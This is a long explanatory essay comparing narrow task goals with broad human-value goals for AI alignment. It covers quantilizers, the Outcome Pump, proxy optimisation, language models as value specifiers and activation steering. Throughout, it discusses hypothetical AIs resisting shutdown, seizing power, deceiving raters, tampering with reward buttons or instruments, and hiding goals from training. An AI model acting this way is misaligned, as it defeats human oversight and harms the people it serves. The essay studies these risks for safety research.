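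Taylor also proved that no other method can offer a better guarantee when designers know only that the base behaviour has limited expected harm. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains that a maximiser may settle on a single action, which might contain all of the hidden harm. Carey adds three conditions. Outperforming a person by some small factor must be good enough, the designers must convey everything important through either the goal or the examples, and the AI must not make rare, enormous benefits rarer. When Carey wrote, it was still undecided whether any pivotal act meets these conditions.

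A comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, says that drawing N actions and taking the best is simpler and works almost as well. This is easy for 100 actions but hopeless for a trillion. A writer who has proposed risk-averse AIs, replying to a reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Quantilizers do have one advantage over the 95 per cent rule. Building a maximiser would be a very unusual action for a person, so a quantilizer has no general reason to choose it.

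### Describing one safe way to do a job

Even a mild optimiser must identify its task correctly. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the test case of an AI that can be trusted to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing more. The AI should not paint everything it finds in case some of it is a car, or run people over while travelling between cars. If it uses tiny machines to spread the paint, switching off the AI must switch off the machines too.

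One proposal is to have the AI draw a cautious boundary around the examples it sees. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits the examples, but "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and covers fewer new cases. An AI that has seen 20 good burritos would likewise make a 21st very similar to them. The programmers might then never have to show it a poisonous burrito labeled as bad.

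At a fixed level of capability, a narrow goal has an advantage because the AI can keep to familiar cases. An AI asked to make a burrito succeeds if the result closely resembles earlier burritos, whereas an AI that serves human values as a whole has to judge situations unlike any its makers have seen. The strawberry task has some of this advantage, because the desired result is familiar even though the method of producing it is new.

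A system can still learn the wrong task from the examples. A comment below the entry describes an experiment in which researchers showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to reproduce what it recognised. The robot learned to hold the block where it only looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. The task was narrow enough for them to notice the failure at once, but a failure would be much harder to notice with a goal such as human flourishing.

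Yudkowsky hoped to handle side effects in a similarly indirect way. "Bad effect" is a complicated idea that depends on human values, but "big effect" may be simpler. An AI that avoids big effects in general, and asks its users about any it can't avoid, would avoid most bad effects. He knew that an AI following a crude version of this rule might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changed, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed its work. Critics argue that deciding which effects matter still depends on human values.

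In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano was sceptical that low impact is easier to teach. He thought an AI would need good predictions of what its user would consider harmful to carry out instructions well, and that if it had those predictions, it could use them directly. Both saw their disagreement as being about which parts of what people want are hard to learn.

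### An AI that thinks about one small space

Bensinger has suggested limiting what an AI thinks about, so that nobody has to define a harmful effect. The AI might think only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres, or only about the contents of a particular five-cubic-foot box. It could then work on a tiny factory without considering its own design, its operators or the internet.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI that ignores the rest of the world can still change it. For example, an AI that builds nanotechnology in a one-metre cube might release as much heat into its surroundings as a nuclear weapon.

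Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows. He was imagining an AI only slightly better than people, which would do most of its work at the level of a competent engineer and reason like a great mathematician only in short, controlled bursts. People could put the box in Antarctica or on the Moon, seal it, and watch for waste. The waste would be dangerous, but the AI would not be designing it to affect the outside world or to get past anyone's precautions. An AI that cared only about the box but could think about everything else would be far more dangerous, because it might plan how to get around its operators.

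Much of this answer assumes a weaker AI, so it doesn't apply when comparing AIs of equal capability. A narrower goal still helps somewhat, because an AI whose whole job fits inside a box can do it without thinking about people, unlike a sovereign. Bensinger guessed that being able to restrict an AI's thinking in this way would get people at least 80 per cent of the way to saving the world. He also said he didn't know what research would make this possible, since it requires control over an AI's thoughts as well as its actions.

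### Following instructions as the goal

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, proposes giving an AI the single goal of following its users' instructions as the users meant them, and checking with them before it does anything with large effects. This goal is narrow only in that it is short to describe, since the instructions can be about any subject and the users decide what they are as they go along.

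Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. Asked to increase sales of one product, the employee would not do so by ruining sales of another. The employee would also ask before clearing a month of the boss's appointments, even if the boss obviously needed a holiday. An AI like this would not need a theory of the ideal future, because people could decide what they wanted one step at a time. It would treat "stop" and "tell me what you really intend" like any other instructions, so even a roughly aligned AI could help its makers find and correct its remaining faults.

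That last benefit depends on the AI improving slowly enough for people to ask the right questions, so it comes partly from supervision. Herd also admits that the goal is dangerous if an AI takes it to extremes. The AI might kill its user after the first instruction to prevent interruptions, or seize power to carry out any later instruction more fully. Wanting to follow future instructions also conflicts with shutting down. Even if the AI works as intended, people may fight over who gives it orders.

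A more basic objection is that the proposal specifies what the AI should want but not how to make it want that. Training may leave the AI with goals that only resemble instruction-following, and nobody can predict how those goals will change once the AI examines them. Herd accepts that the plan fails if the AI isn't trying to do what its users want. In the earlier notation, instruction-following makes S(n) much smaller than S(b), but it doesn't by itself reduce A(n). If Soares is right that aiming is most of the problem, instruction-following makes alignment only modestly easier.

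In a 2025 restatement, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd still considers instruction-following an easier goal than human values, but is less confident than before that it is easy. He is more confident that developers will use it, and says it is already their main target in practice. Two research papers from the same year also replace human values with a smaller target. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes systems whose only overriding goal is to empower a chosen person to guide and correct them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values and proves results about them, first in a simple game where a person may switch the AI off, and then for AIs that make copies of themselves. If training gets each learned component right to within an error ε, and the AI's planning is equally close to the best possible,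 the chance of violating a safety condition stays below a fixed limit. This is progress on specification, since earlier attempts to write down corrigibility had run into contradictions like the broom's button. But the proof assumes that training comes close to the intended values, which Soares and Yudkowsky doubt.

Advocates of limited goals can reply that a near miss is less serious when the goal is limited. Bensinger argues that a rushed attempt at CEV that came out 95 per cent right would carry a far greater risk of vast suffering than an equally imperfect strawberry AI. Wentworth answered that being 5 per cent off everywhere would still give a fairly good future, though being wildly wrong in 5 per cent of situations could be disastrous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, from late 2025. If an AI pursues a long-term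 goal as hard as it can, even a small flaw in the goal may be fatal. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and mostly avoid giving them such long-term goals. An AI of this kind could have some strange motives and still be safe, provided that none of them gave it a reason to take control. A(n) would then be smaller than A(b) even between equally capable AIs, because the makers of the limited AI would not have to get its motives as exactly right.

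## The view that a narrow goal can be harder than a broad one

Some critics think a narrower goal could make a powerful AI harder to align. One argument is that a safe version of the narrow goal has to include most of what people care about anyway, so it is no easier to specify than a broad goal. Another is that doing a single thing and then stopping is an odd aim for the kind of mind that training produces, so a narrow goal is harder to train into an AI than a broad one.

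### A short wish that is not safe

The first argument goes back to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the 2007 essay about the mother in the burning building. The wish-granting machine in the essay, the Outcome Pump, is a tiny time machine with no mind and no knowledge of English. Its user gives each outcome o a reset probability r(o), which is the chance that the pump will turn back time if o happens. The final chance of o is then proportional to

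P(o) × (1 − r(o)),

where P(o) is the ordinary probability of o. If the user sets r to 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1.

The user is in a wheelchair and can't go into the building. They hold up a photograph so that the pump's scanners can identify their mother, and they make a reset less likely the farther she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which makes a reset unlikely because she is now far from the centre. The pump also has a regret button, and a reset is almost certain in any future where the user presses it. That should exclude outcomes the user would hate, but it doesn't exclude a future in which a burning beam falls on the user and kills them before they reach the button.

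Suppose the user forbids explosions. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could keep adding exceptions, but each one covers only one path, and there are far too many paths to list. Yudkowsky thinks the original wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. He gives an example from biology. Some researchers expected selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding, but when experimenters tried it in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism.

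The user wanted their mother to be alive, healthy, free of trauma and in touch with the people she knows. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though they would rather avoid it, but they might not accept the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A machine that shared all of the user's values would be safe, but the user would then not need to make a wish.

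Earlier, the saving in specification, S(b) − S(n), looked almost certainly positive. If Yudkowsky's conclusion is right, it is close to zero, because a safe rescue requires the same values as a safe future. But the essay supports this less strongly than its conclusion suggests. Yudkowsky says that nobody can predict which values a wish will depend on, especially if the wish is longer-term or broader than a rescue. This implies that a smaller wish usually depends on fewer values. The pump also considers every physically possible path, and his later work on task AI was partly a search for machines that don't consider them all.

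In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people who cite the essay as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand or predict human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are, and therefore how much has to go into an AI's goals.

### What optimisation does to whatever a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result about goals that omit something people want. They describe the world by a list of attributes and assume that people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so once the AI has used any spare ones, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The AI has a proxy, a score that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and it raises this score step by step for as long as it can.

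If the process settles down, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it, free some resources and raise its score again. People end up worse off overall only if the ignored attributes can fall far enough and the gains elsewhere are too small to make up for the loss, as they will be if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The harm can be unlimited if there is no limit to how far the ignored attributes can fall in value to people.

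For example, suppose two goods, x and y, share a budget of 10. People's true value is ln x + ln y, but the AI's proxy is only ln x. The best split for people is 5 and 5. The AI starts with 1 unit of x and 9 of y and moves resources towards x.

| x | y | Proxy: ln x | True value: ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
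| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

As x rises, the true value changes at the rate 1/x − 1/y. This is positive until x reaches 5 and negative afterwards, so raising the proxy score increases the true value only up to that point. Between the third row and the last, the AI gives up 99.9 per cent of the remaining y to raise its score by about 0.1, and the true value falls by 6.8. As y approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

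Stopping early avoids the worst of this. If the AI stops anywhere between x = 1 and x = 9, people are no worse off than they were at the start. But the proxy keeps rising after x passes 5, so no one can tell from it where to stop. If the starting point is already 5 and 5, even the first step does harm.

The result also depends on the conditions. If people valued x + y, moving resources between the two would make no difference, because the total would always be 10. If a law kept y at 1 or more, the true value could not fall below 2.20 in this example.

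Leaving a good out of the proxy is also much worse here than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the proxy is ln x + 0.1 ln y, which gives y a tenth of its proper weight. The AI then settles at about 9.09 units of x and 0.91 of y, with a true value of 2.11, so people lose a good deal but not everything. This suggests that a safe wish might not need an exact copy of human morality if it gives some weight to everything important that the AI could sacrifice.

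Without its "nothing else" clause, the strawberry goal would be a terrible proxy, because it ignores nearly everything. The clause resembles a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, in which the AI leaves the attributes outside its proxy unchanged. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit of x, 5 of y and 4 unspent. If it must leave y unchanged, it raises x to 5 and reaches the best split without knowing what y is worth. But somebody still has to tell it to leave y unchanged. Telling it to leave everything unchanged wouldn't work, because no AI can copy a strawberry without changing something.

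The theorem also applies to a broad goal that is meant to capture human values but misses one. Such a goal is still a proxy, and an AI that optimises it without limit will sacrifice the missing value. A narrow goal has the advantage that it can have an end point. An AI told only to raise x to 6 would leave 4 units of y if it stopped there. Mild optimisers, such as quantilizers, are meant to stop in this way.

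### Whether "what people want" is the simpler idea

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thinks the broad goal might be easier to specify. She argued this in a discussion below Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), where Bensinger had said that CEV should wait until a limited AI had ended the immediate danger. Kosoy expects "what a given agent wants" to be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical definition. She doesn't expect this of "a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects", because the last three words cover so much.

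A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because the world is organised that way. An alien biologist who studied a forest would probably arrive at "tree", since much of what is true of one tree is true of the next, but probably not at "weed", which depends on what gardeners want. In Kosoy's argument, "undesirable side effect" is like "weed" because it also depends on what people want. If an AI already has a concept, its makers only have to point to it, but they may have to teach an unnatural concept case by case.

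This can be true even though human values are complicated. "The text of the oldest book in this library" is a short description of a long text because it gives the text's location rather than its contents. Similarly, a general definition of what an agent wants, together with a way to pick out the right people, could specify those people's values without listing them. Anyone with that definition could also use it to specify which side effects are undesirable, but the safe strawberry goal would then contain the whole broad goal in addition to the strawberry task.

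Kosoy's PreDCA is a proposal for expressing this idea mathematically. The AI first works out which programs the physical universe was running before the AI was switched on. It then looks for the programs that count as agents, which would include people but not rocks. It selects the agents that could have prevented it from being switched on and infers what they want. Such an AI would gain nothing by deceiving its makers or taking them apart, because neither would change which programs were running in the past, barring time travel. Kosoy adds that knowing the program behind a person's choices gives the AI more information to use in new situations than a record of those choices does.

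The proposal depends on assumptions that may not hold. Kosoy says that "running" and "agent" are hard to define, and claims to have defined them only to a first approximation. She also assumes that people have approximately well-defined goals. If a person is closer to a loose bundle of instincts and habits, there may be no single answer to what they want until someone decides how to settle the conflicts. Kosoy also warned that if powerful AI turned out to use deep learning, as the most capable systems now do, researchers might not know where in the system to fit such a method.

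A similar dispute took place in the comments on Soares's essay on the sharp left turn. One commenter suggested that any AI trained alongside other agents will learn the difference between serving everyone's preferences and serving one set at the expense of the rest. Training might then naturally settle on the goal "do what is best for all". The reply was that "best" and "all" look simple only because the English words are short. "All" could mean every nervous system, or every algorithm that imagines future scenes and uses them to decide where to walk, and each choice gives a different goal. The first commenter answered that the contrast between cooperation and conflict stays the same whatever the agents prefer. But an AI that learns this contrast could still choose conflict.

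### The replies to Kosoy

Yudkowsky replied that nobody would need CEV if humans had a utility function (a single consistent score for every outcome) and knew what it was. He agreed that if humans wanted only paperclips and knew what paperclips were, they would find it easier to build another paperclip maximiser. So he accepts that some makers can find it easier to build an AI that shares their whole goal.

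He doesn't think humans are in that position. Developers would have to work out what people would want when choosing among options nobody has faced, using data from weak, safe systems and raters whom a capable AI could fool or disassemble. Under those conditions, he thinks it is much harder to train a dangerously intelligent system to follow CEV than to be corrigible.

Kosoy and Yudkowsky are partly comparing different quantities. Kosoy mainly argues that S(b) may be smaller than S(n), while Yudkowsky mainly replies that A(b) is larger than A(n). PreDCA can address the problem of fooled raters, but only if developers can write its definition of what people want into the AI and get the AI to act on it. If Soares is right that the first powerful minds will have no place where developers can insert a goal, that definition won't help any more than a short definition of diamond would.

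Wentworth's view was closer to Kosoy's. He doubted that anyone could define limited impact or corrigibility without a lot of information about human values. An AI that copies a strawberry warms the air and moves trillions of molecules, and people care about almost none of those changes, but they would care very much about a small change to the water supply. The designers also have to say what the AI should be corrigible to, since an order an operator gives freely is different from the same order given at gunpoint. Wentworth concluded that values are both necessary and sufficient, while corrigibility and task designs are not.

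He also argued that a CEV maximiser would accept some correction anyway, because people want their AIs to be correctable. An imperfect version might therefore let its makers improve it. But he would not rely on this without theory and evidence about how imperfect the first version could be.

The worked example suggests a limit to Wentworth's argument about impact. An AI may need to know which attributes matter without knowing precisely how much each one matters, and a rough list of attributes is less than the whole of human morality. However, the list gets longer as an AI becomes more capable, because it can affect more things. Two equally capable AIs could do the same damage, but the one with the narrower job would less often have to make trade-offs that depend on exact weights. Bensinger answered Wentworth with his proposal for an AI that thinks about only one small space.

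Bensinger accepted Kosoy's reason for saying that task AI is not strictly easier than CEV, but he still thinks it is easier. His main argument was that time will be short. Once people know how to build AI of this kind, he expects them to have between a few months and a few years before someone destroys the world with it. He thinks a limited task could work out within that time, but he does not think CEV could. Kosoy hopes to avoid the deadline by working out how to align such systems before anyone can build them.

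Bensinger allowed that tasks and corrigibility might be harder than CEV but said he would still choose them. Although a harder problem should take longer, his choice makes sense if "harder" means harder to define cleanly, because a rushed and inelegant solution could still be good enough for one job. He also accepted a drawback, describing alignment for a strawberry-like task as much more brittle than alignment for CEV because it depends on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

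The two also discussed his warning that a slightly wrong CEV could cause vast suffering. He told Kosoy he meant that even a tiny chance of this would be terrifying, not that it was likely. His warning is therefore a reason to fear a failed attempt at the broad goal more, but it is little evidence of how often such attempts would fail.

Other comments on Soares's essay distinguish between hitting a target and staying on it. One compares human values to a teacup and corrigibility to an empty swimming pool at the top of a mountain. In this comparison, the pool is easier to land in than the teacup, and whatever lands there tends to stay, but anything that misses it slides all the way down the mountain. Another commenter expected corrigibility to carry over very badly to new conditions, ordinary values to carry over tolerably, and principles for weighing values against one another to carry over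 well.

Another comment gives a reason corrigibility might not last. AlphaZero can win at Go while its opponent tries to disrupt its plans, and training could favour this kind of persistence in general. An AI that persists with its goal whenever someone weaker interferes would also resist correction by its operators. This is plausible, but the commenters offered no measurements, and the persistence would be just as much of a problem with a broad goal that was slightly wrong.

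### Objections to the strawberry task itself

Another commenter on the essay doubted that alignment is about equally difficult for every target and thought the strawberry task might be an especially hard one. The commenter suspected that even an aligned AI would fail it. To pass, the AI would have to be indifferent to its own survival and do nothing while more than 150,000 people died each day and other developers moved closer to building something dangerous. An AI that cared about people would want to help. If a well-aligned AI could fail the task, passing it may require more than people need from an AI to survive.

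This is a good objection to using the strawberry task as a test for every kind of aligned AI, but a weaker one to task AI, whose designers are not trying to make it act out of concern for everyone. An AI that did care about everyone might also wait, much as people who care about strangers will hold back if someone they trust tells them to. Soares allowed for something like this when he said an AI could pass the test by being very well attuned to the human idea of inaction.

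The critic also thinks that copying one strawberry is a strange thing for a mind to value above all else. Even someone with a deep understanding of human motivation would find it very hard to raise a child who cared about that and little else. The critic points out that no known intelligence has values like that, and expects AIs trained by reward to acquire their values in a similar way to people.

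But an AI could copy a strawberry without valuing strawberry copies for their own sake, just as a clerk can photocopy a page without caring about photocopies. An AI whose goal was to follow instructions could copy the strawberry because it was told to. The hard part would then be getting the AI to care about following instructions, which people at least sometimes do. The comparison with children also assumes that AI training is similar enough to human learning that we can predict one from the other.

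The critic also finds it hard to see how anyone could train a mind to be sophisticated and then have it "stop on a dime" after one task and do "nothing else". The critic imagines an AI learning to get through mazes. It starts with simple habits, such as heading for a red exit when one is near, and these grow into the ability to plan whenever an exit seems close. Finishing one maze doesn't remove that ability, so the next maze will trigger it again. Similarly, an AI that has learned to bring one puppy into existence is likely to use the same thinking again to produce another. It would also realise that it could produce no more puppies if someone switched it off.

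If this is right, it is hard to train an AI to have an end point, even though the end point takes only a few words to describe. The argument applies most directly to an AI that learned by doing the same kind of task repeatedly for reward. Developers could reward an AI for stopping, but the critic's view gives some reason to expect that it would learn to stop only in situations like those in training.

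The critic believed that getting an AI to fill the future with dogs would be far easier than the strawberry task, and that getting it to make lots of diamonds would be only a little harder than dogs. Many people already care about dogs, so at least one process produces minds with that goal. The critic didn't give a full argument for the ranking. Soares also ranks diamonds as easier than the strawberry task.

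In both rankings, goals with limited scope are harder to instil. The easier goals are still not safe, since an AI that turned the world into diamonds or kennels would be a catastrophe even if its makers had reliably given it that goal. The rankings also don't show that human values as a whole are easier to instil than the strawberry goal, because the diamond and dog goals each concern only one kind of thing, even though the AI can always make more of it.

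Someone else in the discussion complained that the strawberry task doesn't correspond to anything people want. A defender replied that it resembles the most promising pivotal acts in both difficulty and the kind of problem it poses. The first critic claimed that the task may be significantly harder than those acts, in which case developers could fail at it and still have an AI good enough to prevent disaster. Nobody in the exchange compared the two in detail. Yudkowsky has said that his usual example of a pivotal act, tiny machines that melt GPUs, would take a lot of alignment work because the machines would have to operate in the open world among countless complicated details. In that respect, the strawberry task may be easier if it is done in a closed room.

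## The view that language models have made goals easy to convey

Kosoy hoped for a short mathematical definition of what people want. Barnett thinks language models already provide something more practical, because a developer can describe an outcome to a model in plain English and ask whether it is good. If the answers are reliable, conveying a complicated goal may be almost as easy as conveying a simple one.

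### What Barnett claimed

Barnett made his argument in 2023, the year OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He agrees that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger always thought it would be harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them. He rejects the claim, which some people were making at the time, that MIRI had expected AIs to have trouble understanding human values and that GPT-4 had proved it wrong.

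His claim is about value specification, by which he means an explicit value function that people can consult. He collects passages in which MIRI called this hard. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI wrote that writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In a talk the same year, Soares distinguished choosing an AI's objective from getting the AI to pursue it, and said MIRI was working on both problems.

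Barnett argued that GPT-4 goes a long way towards solving the first of these problems. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its users mean, even when they word requests loosely, and it does so in text that people can read and check. He expected that developers would be able to show a later model an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the first problem was fully solved. He concluded that MIRI should expect alignment to be somewhat easier than it had thought.

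Barnett argues for judging a superintelligence against an ordinary person's judgement, though that may seem too low a standard, because MIRI uses that standard in its own examples. In the essay about the burning building, the difficulty is capturing the judgements the wisher would make, and one person's brain contains all of them.

In a reply to Barnett, Soares described picking something worth optimising for as less than 20 per cent of the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying human values as a whole has a difficulty of 20 units, specifying the strawberry goal has a difficulty of 5, and aiming an AI at either goal has a difficulty of 80. Narrowing the goal then reduces the total difficulty from 100 units to 85. If language models make specifying either goal nine-tenths less difficult, narrowing the goal reduces the total only from 82 to 80.5. Barnett is more hopeful than Soares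 about alignment in general, but his argument also implies that narrowing the goal helps little. It would help more if complicated goals were also harder to aim at, as Yudkowsky thinks they are.

### Predicting what people want and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied that putting something into an AI's predictions is different from putting it into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He compared the value of better predictions for alignment to that of smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The finished machine might use them, but the lack of them is not what stops people from building one. Barnett answered that he had already granted all this, and that Yudkowsky was replying to other people's cruder argument.

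Yudkowsky added that the hidden complexity of wishes makes it harder and more dangerous to install a preference than it would be if the preference were very simple. Bensinger argued that to give an AI an accurate picture of the world economy, developers need only make it good at reasoning and teach it some basic facts, and it can work out the rest. He saw no such shortcut for making an AI value one complicated state of the economy. He called the complexity of value a multiplier on the difficulty of instilling the right preferences, but didn't say how large the multiplier is. On this account, A(b) is larger than A(n), so a narrower goal helps with aiming too.

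The commenter 1a3orn disputed the contrast between beliefs and preferences, arguing that if half of a model's training examples reward it for doing the right thing, training penalises a wrong preference as much as a false belief. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise diamond. Suppose the AI wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that the best way to do so is to make diamonds, perhaps because its programmers want them. It will score as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds. Bensinger also argued that if training gets an AI halfway, so that it likes carbon atoms, this partial progress does not push it to learn the rest of the goal.

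1a3orn argued that feedback becomes more detailed as a model improves. For example, once a model has learned never to lie, training will penalize it for refusing to lie to Nazis. This is a fair answer to the concern that a model might learn only part of a complicated goal, and it suggests that such a goal need not be much harder to train than a simple one. It does not address the case of the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI makes no mistakes in training for feedback to correct.

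Another participant restated Barnett's argument as the claim that developers could now convey roughly human values with one line of code that tells the AI to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. A defender of MIRI objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this solves part of alignment.

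The commenter replied that phoning a friend fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model inside the AI. The friend doesn't know the background to the decision, can't take it all in over the phone, and thinks more slowly than the AI. The language model shares the AI's understanding of the world and its train of thought. The commenter compared it to a caller who is as clever as you are and plugged directly into your brain.

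This shows that the adviser could keep up with the AI, but not that the AI would act on the advice. Designers are still better off than in the older picture of AI, where they had to say what a machine should value before anything inside it represented those values. That was the difficulty in the diamond problem. If a model already has the concept, designers can try to point to it, though the commenter who drew this contrast thought that pointing was still hard.

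Some participants questioned whether anyone can tell if a language model cares about what people want or only predicts it. One asked what evidence about GPT-4's inner workings could show that it only predicts. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem was making powerful AIs care robustly, which means that they have no conflicting concerns and that they still care in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if developers could build models that resist every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) without separate filters on inputs and outputs.

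### Judgements that have to survive a search

Soares objected for a different reason. He thinks the hard part of value specification is finding concepts that stay good when a powerful AI optimises for them, whereas a model can easily work out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett thought Soares was understating what GPT-4 could do.

*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) raises the same worry about the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models. The paper treats the models' nuanced grasp of human values as good news. But Claude and people may agree about what is good in the present world and still disagree about the improvements a future Claude finds by searching hard for whatever seems best to it.

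Suppose one outcome in every million is a terrible one that a model rates as wonderful. Someone who asks the model about a few hundred outcomes will probably never notice. But an AI that searches ten million outcomes for the highest rating will find about ten of these errors, and may well choose one. A model's ratings can therefore be as reliable as a person's in conversation and still be unsafe to maximise. An AI that needs only an acceptable result can search far fewer outcomes, which is one reason to prefer a limited task even if language models have made broad goals easy to describe.

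### Concepts that human writing may lack

Yudkowsky also argued that language models have learned the wrong concepts. He would not put a model's idea of human morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather install corrigibility, low impact and soft optimisation (another name for mild optimisation), which he says are missing from the training text because humans do not have those values. If he is right, language models have made the broad goal easier to specify but not the safe narrow one, and S(b) − S(n) could be negative.

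One commenter replied that people do discuss these ideas, and that corrigibility mostly elaborates on the instruction to keep doing what certain people say. Developers could use a model's knowledge of such concepts to define an alignment goal, at least as a first approximation. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows how reliable that knowledge would remain as the model kept learning and encountered new situations.

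The commenter is right that the training text describes corrigibility, but it mostly lacks examples of the behaviour. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that MIRI's 2014 proposal was for AIs that stay corrigible even as they become smarter and more powerful. No person has been in that position, so a model has to extrapolate from descriptions and from people who accept correction for ordinary reasons. It has to extrapolate less to learn human kindness, because people have written about kindness from experience.

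### Whether a value function can be connected to an AI

In 2024, Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about the Outcome Pump. Barnett said that a good value function would make the problem easier. Instead of making an AI care about something as complex as human values, developers would only have to make it care about the function, which is simple because they could connect it to the AI directly.

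Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist in some physical form, such as a person who presses a button when things go well. If the AI experiments to find out what controls the button, it will discover that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or by building a robot to seize the button.

Barnett replied that this assumes the AI will manage to deceive or take over its supervisor. He expects the supervisor to stay in control because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and because people can check and monitor the AI with the help of tools that have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky said Barnett was raising later proposals that his essay was not about. The essay makes only the narrower point that a crisp physical description will not capture what you want, and Barnett didn't dispute that.

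Another commenter thought that machines could now compute remarkably good specifications of human value, and that the remaining difficulty was getting an AI to adopt such a specification as its own values. On this view, the difficulty is again in aiming the AI at a goal, and tampering makes that harder for narrow goals too. For example, if a laboratory uses instruments to compare the cells of two strawberries, an AI could tamper with the instruments instead of copying the strawberry.

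### The case that models are easy to steer

Pope and Nora Belrose make a broader case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes considers this much too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If Pope and Belrose are right, A(g), the term that Soares thinks dominates, is small for any goal that developers are likely to choose.

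Pope has compared controlling an AI with controlling a person. Parents and schools can influence only a small part of what a child experiences, and cannot choose what the child's brain finds rewarding. Developers choose all of an AI's training data and the reward for each action. They can test the result in millions of situations, restore the AI to its exact earlier state, and try something else. They can also change the network's internal activity while it runs, which nobody can do to a person's brain with any precision.

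Pope and Belrose argue that these powers would also catch an AI that was secretly planning to kill its makers. They say gradient descent adjusts every part of the network, so it would weaken the parts that produce the plan and repurpose them for something that improved performance. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds Soares's worry that training may give an AI only a goal that correlates with the intended one.

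Developers' access to the network is also less useful than it sounds. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* says there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding them, and that research into what the weights do is slow.

Pope argues that jailbreaks, which look like evidence against his view, show users controlling a model after its developers have, much as a ping-pong ball changes direction because someone hits it. This is a good defence of the claim that models are steerable, but it counts against the claim that they keep a goal. An AI that follows whoever steered it last does not reliably pursue any goal, broad or narrow.

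### One steering method, step by step

Researchers can now measure how well it works to change a model's internal state directly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested a method called contrastive activation addition on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its state at each word or part of a word is a long list of numbers (4,096 in three of the four models). The method finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour, then shifts the numbers in that direction.

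The researcher first collects questions with two opposite answers. For corrigibility, one answer accepts correction or shutdown and the other resists it, and Raj built the direction from 204 such pairs. The model reads each question with each answer, and the researcher records its state at the answer. With h⁺ for the state after the answer that shows the behaviour, h⁻ for the state after the opposite answer, and N for the number of pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

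v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its state x at one layer:

x′ = x + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away, without changing the weights. If a state had only two numbers, one pair might give (3, 1) and (1, 2), and another (4, 0) and (2, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, −3), and their average, v, is (2, −2). With α = 0.5, a state of (5, 5) becomes (6, 4).

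Raj steered seven behaviours, including corrigibility, sycophancy (flattery) and refusal, in both directions. He rescaled the vectors so that strengths were comparable within a layer, and searched for the layer where steering worked best. He then chose the settings that gave the largest effect while keeping losses on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and tried those settings unchanged on new questions.

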